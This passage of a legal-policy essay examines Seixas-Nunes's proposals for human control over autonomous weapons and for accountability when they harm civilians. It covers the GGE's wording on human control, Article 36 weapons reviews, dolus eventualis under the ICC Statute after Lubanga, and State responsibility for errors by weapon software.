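The ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles shows how a rule would work. Its task is purely defensive, and its targets have nobody inside (*what*). It operates on the open sea, where there may be no civilians nearby (*where*), and it follows fixed rules, which makes it fairly predictable (*how*). Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept level 4 for exclusively defensive systems, and give Israel's Iron Dome as an example. At that level, the gun may fire by itself, provided that a sailor supervises it and can stop it.

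The required level of control depends on the facts. If the navy sets the same gun to fire at crewed boats, the model requires at least level 3, even in waters with no civilians, so that somebody can check whether the crew is wounded or trying to surrender. If ferries use those waters, the exception for civilian-free settings no longer applies, and the default returns. Replacing the fixed rules with learned software, or the gun with a loitering drone, also moves the requirement towards levels 1 and 2.

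These levels are meant to serve three purposes: human control should act as a fail-safe against attacks on civilians, preserve the conditions for holding someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. The gun at level 4 does well on the last purpose because no one is inside the missile. It does less well on the first because the model allows supervision alone in a case where, as Singapore's delegate observed, the supervisor may have only seconds to act. In practice, much of the sailor's control will consist of deciding when to switch the gun on and which part of the sky it may cover.

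The model is much stricter for the weapons that Seixas-Nunes has in mind. An AWS that acts without intervention or supervision is at level 5, and none of the exceptions that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose allows less human control than level 4. If the system also learns, their model would normally require level 1 or 2, where a person chooses the targets and the weapon is no longer an AWS by his definition. For most AWS, their version of meaningful human control would amount to a ban until States agreed otherwise.

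Seixas-Nunes could reply that, under his test of better compliance, the law should prefer an AWS at level 5 if it harmed fewer civilians than soldiers at level 1. That is a good reply about the fail-safe, but it does not meet the demand that a moral agent decide who dies. It also does not show that someone would be accountable for the remaining errors, a problem he addresses through State responsibility and criminal law.

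### "Meaningful", "mindful" and the GGE's wording

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) argues that the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" is too vague to be useful in practice. Some people take it to require a hand on the trigger, while others would count the work of an engineer who wrote part of the targeting code years earlier. Holland Michel also finds the term too passive, since an army could install a kill switch that nobody ever touches and claim to have control.

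The proposed replacement is "mindful" human control, in which the user is attentive, undistracted and aware of their own biases. A weapon's interface might, for example, make the user check other sources for civilians near a target before approving an attack. This usefully adds the person's state of mind to the discussion of "loops", which covers only where the person is in the process. But "mindful" is hardly more precise than "meaningful", and a court would struggle to establish whether an operator had been paying attention. The proposal also assumes that a user is involved during the attack, whereas an AWS, as Seixas-Nunes defines it, operates without one.

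The drafts of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) avoided the word "meaningful". A 2024 version of the rolling text referred to "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", which Article 36 (2024) treated as equivalent to meaningful human control. By December 2025, the phrase in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) had become "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch was relaxed about the term. It was more concerned that the text did not clearly prohibit weapons that lacked such control, and that the chair had deleted a requirement for their effects to be adequately predictable and explainable.

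The chair had also moved the phrase from the draft's section on existing IHL to its section on duties specific to these weapons, according to the *CCW Report*, a bulletin on the talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The move bears on whether human control is already a legal duty or would be a new one.

At the final session, which began on 31 August 2026, the wording changed again, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel said the earlier wording suggested continuous human control over the system, whereas people might exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. The United Kingdom also supported the change, arguing that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls a State might need. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but could accept the new one. Bangladesh worried that a reference to controlling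 the weapon "directly or indirectly" would let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural".

The GGE's final report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, replaced the rolling text. According to the chair's summary, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed this requirement but said Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text.

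Governments can still read the requirement in very different ways. Before the adoption, according to the United Nations, Turkey stated for the record that it understood the words to create no new legal standard and not to demand constant direct control. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand, which is close to the control through programming that would make Seixas-Nunes's position consistent. Russia agreed that human control was important but wanted each State to choose its form. The ICRC continued to use the older phrase, urging States in its 18 November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), to act to preserve "meaningful human control".

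The report's measures for reducing risk may be harder to satisfy than its wording on control for an AWS of the kind Seixas-Nunes describes. According to the chair, these measures depend on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. A State could meet this requirement for a neural network by testing it thoroughly in the conditions where it will fight. But if the network is as unpredictable as Seixas-Nunes believes, no amount of mission planning will satisfy the requirement.

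## Regulation through existing law and a change to the International Criminal Court's statute

Seixas-Nunes's own proposal starts with the duties that existing law requires States to meet before they use an AWS. If an AWS then causes unlawful harm, responsibility depends on why the harm occurred. For one of the possible causes, he wants States to amend the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC).

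### Duties before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a State that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The fourth chapter of the 2022 book, *AWS and the IHL Requirements*, treats this review as a precondition for using an AWS. Seixas-Nunes puts the burden of proving compliance on roboticists.

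Article 36 reviews suit rifles better than weapons that use neural networks. A rifle will work much the same next year as it does today, so lawyers can review it once. An AWS may perform well in one landscape and badly in another, and a software update can change its behaviour after lawyers have approved it. Reviewers could repeat the tests after every update and approve the weapon only for conditions similar to those tested, but Article 36 does not explicitly require this. It also does not require States to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them.

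Seixas-Nunes bases the duty to train on Common Article 1 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, in which States undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions. He reads "ensure" as creating positive duties, including a duty to instruct armed forces, and above all commanders, in IHL whatever technology they use. He cites the international lawyer Marco Longobardo, who argues that military programmers must be experts in using AWS and that a State's training may count when lawyers assess whether it took proper precautions in an attack.

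Seixas-Nunes also wants programmers to share the duty to take precautions. Article 57 of the Protocol places this duty on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, which Jensen reads as covering every level of command and decision-making. Seixas-Nunes first calls this reading debatable because of the Protocol's drafting history, but a page later he endorses it for everyone who designs or programs an AWS for a specific mission.

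He cites two civilian scandals to show the harm bad programming can do. The British Post Office prosecuted branch managers for years based on false figures from its Horizon accounting system, and Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from welfare recipients who did not owe it. An army may be just as slow as the Post Office to admit that its software is at fault.

### Malfunctions, accidents and errors

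In the book's introduction, Seixas-Nunes distinguishes three causes of unlawful harm. A malfunction is a hardware failure. An accident results from human fault, for example in design, programming or maintenance. An error arises when the software misinterprets data, or otherwise departs from its mission, without human fault.

Consider an invented example. A State sends an AWS to destroy armoured vehicles on a road, and it destroys a bus full of civilians.

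If a heat sensor breaks in flight and the distorted image makes the bus look like a troop carrier, the case is a malfunction. Seixas-Nunes holds no individual responsible, and considers the problem an old one because any weapon can break. He does not say in the introduction whether the State is responsible instead. According to Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, lawyers usually treat a mechanical malfunction as *force majeure*, an event beyond the State's control that excuses it, so the State is probably not responsible. If a technician had skipped an inspection that would have revealed the fault, the case would be an accident.

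Now suppose the sensor works, but tests show that the software sometimes mistakes a bus with luggage on its roof for an armoured vehicle. The programmer sees the results, realises that civilians may die, and releases the software anyway to meet a deadline. Seixas-Nunes calls this an "accident", though the word doesn't suit a risk that the programmer knowingly took. He would hold the programmer criminally responsible, but the ICC may be unable to convict.

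Finally, suppose everyone did their job carefully, but smoke from a burning field and a tarpaulin on the bus produce an image unlike any in the training data or the tests, and the software classifies the bus as an armoured vehicle. Seixas-Nunes attributes violations caused by such errors to "the deploying state alone" in the summary of the book's fifth chapter.

A court would have to work out which of these things had happened. Seixas-Nunes therefore wants programmers to install "factual algorithms", which would record the factors the system weighed when it selected a target. Storing the images and the resulting classifications is easy, but recording the reasons for a classification is much harder if neural networks are as opaque as Seixas-Nunes believes. Outside investigators would also need the State's cooperation, because the State would hold the records.

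The three causes may also be hard to separate. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo responds to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who expects AWS to misidentify targets less often than soldiers. Heller argues that an accountability gap is a concern only if it is larger than the existing gap for soldiers' honest mistakes. Bo agrees that a gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable, because calling an error a "mistake" can hide failures throughout the targeting process.

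Bo argues that human and machine errors also affect each other. People choose and label the training data, and the software's output then influences other people's decisions. The bus in the invented example might have been hit because the training data contained few local buses, the programmer dismissed a strange test result, the commander extended the mission and dust covered the lens. Seixas-Nunes's scheme offers no obvious way to classify such a case.

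State and individual responsibility "operate concurrently and complementarily", Boutin writes in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, so a court could convict the programmer while the State also answered for the attack. The court would still have to avoid blaming someone just because they were nearest to the attack. Bo points to aviation, where responsibility stayed focused on pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

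### Why the programmer may escape Article 30

Under Article 30 of the ICC Statute, the court can normally convict people only if they acted with "intent and knowledge". For a consequence such as a death, they must either mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The programmer in the example does not want a bus destroyed and knows only that this might happen.

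Criminal lawyers in much of continental Europe distinguish three degrees of intention, or *dolus*. Someone who wants a result acts with *dolus directus* of the first degree. Someone who bombs an aircraft to claim the insurance on its cargo may not want the crew to die, but knows that they almost certainly will, and so acts with *dolus directus* of the second degree regarding their deaths. Someone acts with *dolus eventualis*, the weakest degree, when they foresee that the result may follow, accept this and go ahead. Recklessness, the closest common-law concept to *dolus eventualis*, means consciously taking an unjustified risk, whether or not the person has accepted the result.

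Seixas-Nunes argues that Article 30 covers only *dolus directus*, so a programmer would escape punishment if uncertain whether a crime would occur. He thinks the danger and opacity of AWS justify a lower threshold, and warns that not having one could lead to a "decriminalisation of IHL".

The programmer is less certain to escape criminal liability if an army uses the weapon widely. If the software misreads one bus in 200, the chance of a mistake is 0.5% on a mission where it encounters a single bus. If the army's systems encounter 1,000 buses during a war, and each mistake is independent of the others, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A prosecutor could argue that a programmer who knew these figures was virtually certain that some bus would be hit. Bo found no prosecutions for war crimes committed with AWS, so it is unknown how a court would respond.

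### What the judges decided in Lubanga

The ICC tried Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, for recruiting and using child soldiers. The judges had to interpret Article 30, though the case did not involve autonomous weapons.

Seixas-Nunes's account of the Lubanga case in the 2022 article contradicts itself. He writes that the pre-trial chamber accepted *dolus eventualis* and that the trial and appeals chambers later agreed. He then discusses the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, in which a pre-trial chamber rejected the concept in 2009, and writes that the Lubanga trial and appeals chambers later agreed with that rejection. He cites paragraphs 447 and 448 of the Lubanga appeal judgment for both claims, and also cites paragraph 1011 of the 2012 trial judgment for the second.

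He is right that the court rejected *dolus eventualis*. According to Badar's *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*, the pre-trial chamber in Lubanga held in January 2007 that Article 30 covers all three degrees of *dolus*, but it refrained from relying on *dolus eventualis* in another case in September 2008. The Bemba decision followed, and the trial judges in Lubanga agreed with it in 2012. On appeal in 2014, the ICC held that the words "will occur" refer to events of which there is "virtual certainty".

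In the July 2022 blog post, Seixas-Nunes writes that the Lubanga case "opened the door" to a higher level of responsibility for programmers. He mentions the initial acceptance of *dolus eventualis* but not its rejection by later judges. This slip does little to weaken his proposal, because the Statute would not need amending if the ICC had accepted *dolus eventualis*.

### What an amendment would reach

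An amendment would first have to define *dolus eventualis*, because lawyers disagree about what it means. The criminal lawyer Kai Ambos, whom Badar (2009) quotes, objected that the Bemba judges' interpretation was "by no means the only one" and that Article 30 might already include some stricter versions of the concept.

The 2007 decision shows how much the definition matters. If the risk was substantial, the judges could infer from the suspect's decision to go ahead that the suspect had accepted the result, but if the risk was low, the suspect must have accepted the result clearly or expressly. A prosecutor might struggle to prove this against a programmer who knew there was a 0.5% chance of the result and hoped it would not happen.

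The wording of particular crimes could also limit the effect of changing Article 30. The Statute defines the war crime of attacking civilians as "intentionally directing attacks" against them. If States changed only Article 30, defence lawyers could argue that "intentionally" still required more than *dolus eventualis*.

Seixas-Nunes is also unclear about how culpable a programmer must be before facing punishment. He proposes *dolus eventualis*, which requires foreseeing the risk. But he also writes that designers and programmers should be accountable for harm caused by "lack of due care" in assessing risks, which describes negligence. A programmer who never tests the software on buses may be negligent without foreseeing the risk. Under his amendment, a programmer who ran the test and found the flaw could be prosecuted, while one who skipped it might not be. This might discourage programmers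 from looking for flaws or recording them.

The amendment would be too broad if it required only a general awareness of danger. Seixas-Nunes regards neural networks as inherently unpredictable, so anyone who programs one for an AWS presumably knows that it may kill civilians unlawfully, and nearly every error could become a crime by the programmer. To keep his distinction between accidents and errors, the law would have to require awareness of a more specific risk, such as the weapon mistaking buses for armoured vehicles.

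National courts may offer an easier route. Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, writes that war crimes generally require "willful" conduct and that recklessness is enough for some of them. The programmer who knowingly released flawed software might therefore already be guilty under some national laws. But Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report continuing debate about whether recklessness is enough for war crimes, and find it difficult to say when a developer's work amounts to participation in one. A State that wanted to prosecute programmers could settle both points in its own criminal code.

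Seixas-Nunes has good reason to doubt that States will amend the Statute. Two thirds of the ICC's members would have to adopt a change to Article 30, and seven eighths would have to ratify it before it took effect. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members, so the court could generally try their programmers only for crimes committed on the territory of a State that accepts its jurisdiction.

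He may have developed other options since the book. According to his Boston College Law School profile, he has since then been publishing on "new forms of individual accountability" for AWS, but the profile does not describe these forms or name the publications.

### Whether the State answers for errors

Amending criminal law would not help in the case of the bus that the software misread in the smoke, because nobody foresaw the mistake. Seixas-Nunes claims in the book's introduction that treaties and customary law already provide "ample grounds" to hold the deploying State directly responsible for such errors.

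A State is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches its international obligations. As Pacholska explains, the state of mind of the people involved is in principle irrelevant. State responsibility therefore avoids the obstacle that Article 30 creates for prosecutors, but in the case of an error, both attribution and breach are still difficult to establish.

The rules of attribution concern the conduct of people. Special regimes cover damage from space objects and some hazardous activities, but no general rule makes a State responsible for its objects. Pacholska therefore bases State responsibility on the commander's conduct. A commander who cannot foresee that an AWS will attack only lawful targets breaks the law by using it, and the State is responsible for that breach. This responsibility depends on a person's wrongdoing, whereas Seixas-Nunes defines an error as having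 no link to human behaviour.

There may also be no breach. Pacholska describes a military base with an automated gun that can target people. Villagers carrying machetes for protection flee towards the base at night and ignore warnings. In one version, the commander asks sentries to check, they wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander authorises the gun to fire. If no other precaution was feasible, Pacholska considers this an honest and reasonable mistake that does not violate the rule of distinction. In the other, nobody checks before the gun fires, and the State has breached the rules on both precautions and distinction.

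Some lawyers reject the exception for honest mistakes because they think an attack on civilians breaks the rule whatever the attacker believed. Pacholska finds "modest" support for the exception in court decisions and State practice. In 2005, for example, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property but found no evidence that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully.

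If the exception holds, responsibility for the bus depends on what the commander could have done. If someone could have checked the target before the attack, the State is probably responsible. If the State had reviewed the weapon properly and no further check was feasible, it could argue that it broke no rule. Seixas-Nunes could reply that a State assumes the risk when it fields software it knows to be unpredictable. That is a good answer to a plea of *force majeure*, which is unavailable to a State that has assumed the risk, but it does not establish a breach.

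Pacholska also thinks it could be unfair to blame a commander who used a properly reviewed weapon in conditions like those of its tests. Pacholska proposes treating fully autonomous weapons as agents of the State, so that their conduct would be directly attributable to it. Pacholska presents this as a change to the law and limits it to future systems that can rewrite their own operating rules beyond a preset framework. The proposal would give Seixas-Nunes the direct responsibility he wants, but he would have to accept a machine as an agent, at least for this purpose.

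Crootof's "war torts" would avoid these difficulties by making States pay for serious violations by AWS, much as companies pay for harm from dangerous activities. Crootof agrees with Seixas-Nunes that no one should be criminally liable when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. But requiring States to pay even without fault would go beyond existing law, so they would have to accept a new rule.

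### The accountability trap

Seixas-Nunes raised a more practical objection to his own approach before the book came out. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Procedural Accountability Gap* (2021), he argues that deploying States have duties under Common Article 1 and Article 36, but that in practice they "tend to fall silent" about their obligations on weapons. He warns of an "accountability trap", in which nobody takes the reality of AWS seriously and violations go unanswered.

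This is hard to reconcile with his claim that there is no responsibility gap, unless that claim is only about what the law says. The law may make a State responsible for an error even though nobody can force the State to admit it. The word "procedural" in the article's title suggests he has this distinction in mind.

Much of his approach takes place inside defence ministries, so secrecy is a serious problem for it. If a State publishes nothing about an Article 36 review, outsiders cannot tell whether the review tested the software on civilian buses. After an attack, the government usually investigates itself and controls the evidence. International courts can rarely hear a case against a State without its consent, and Pacholska notes that the Eritrea-Ethiopia commission's power to rule on violations of IHL was exceptionally rare.

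Governments can also compensate victims without admitting that they broke the law. The United States eventually paid the families of those killed when the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, but did not accept legal liability.

Bo and colleagues recommend that States share information about how they review weapons, train their forces and investigate harmful incidents. They also want States to clarify what intent, knowledge and care the law requires of each person who develops or uses an AWS. States could do both under existing law, but they would have to be willing to discuss the duties that Seixas-Nunes found they tend to stay silent about.
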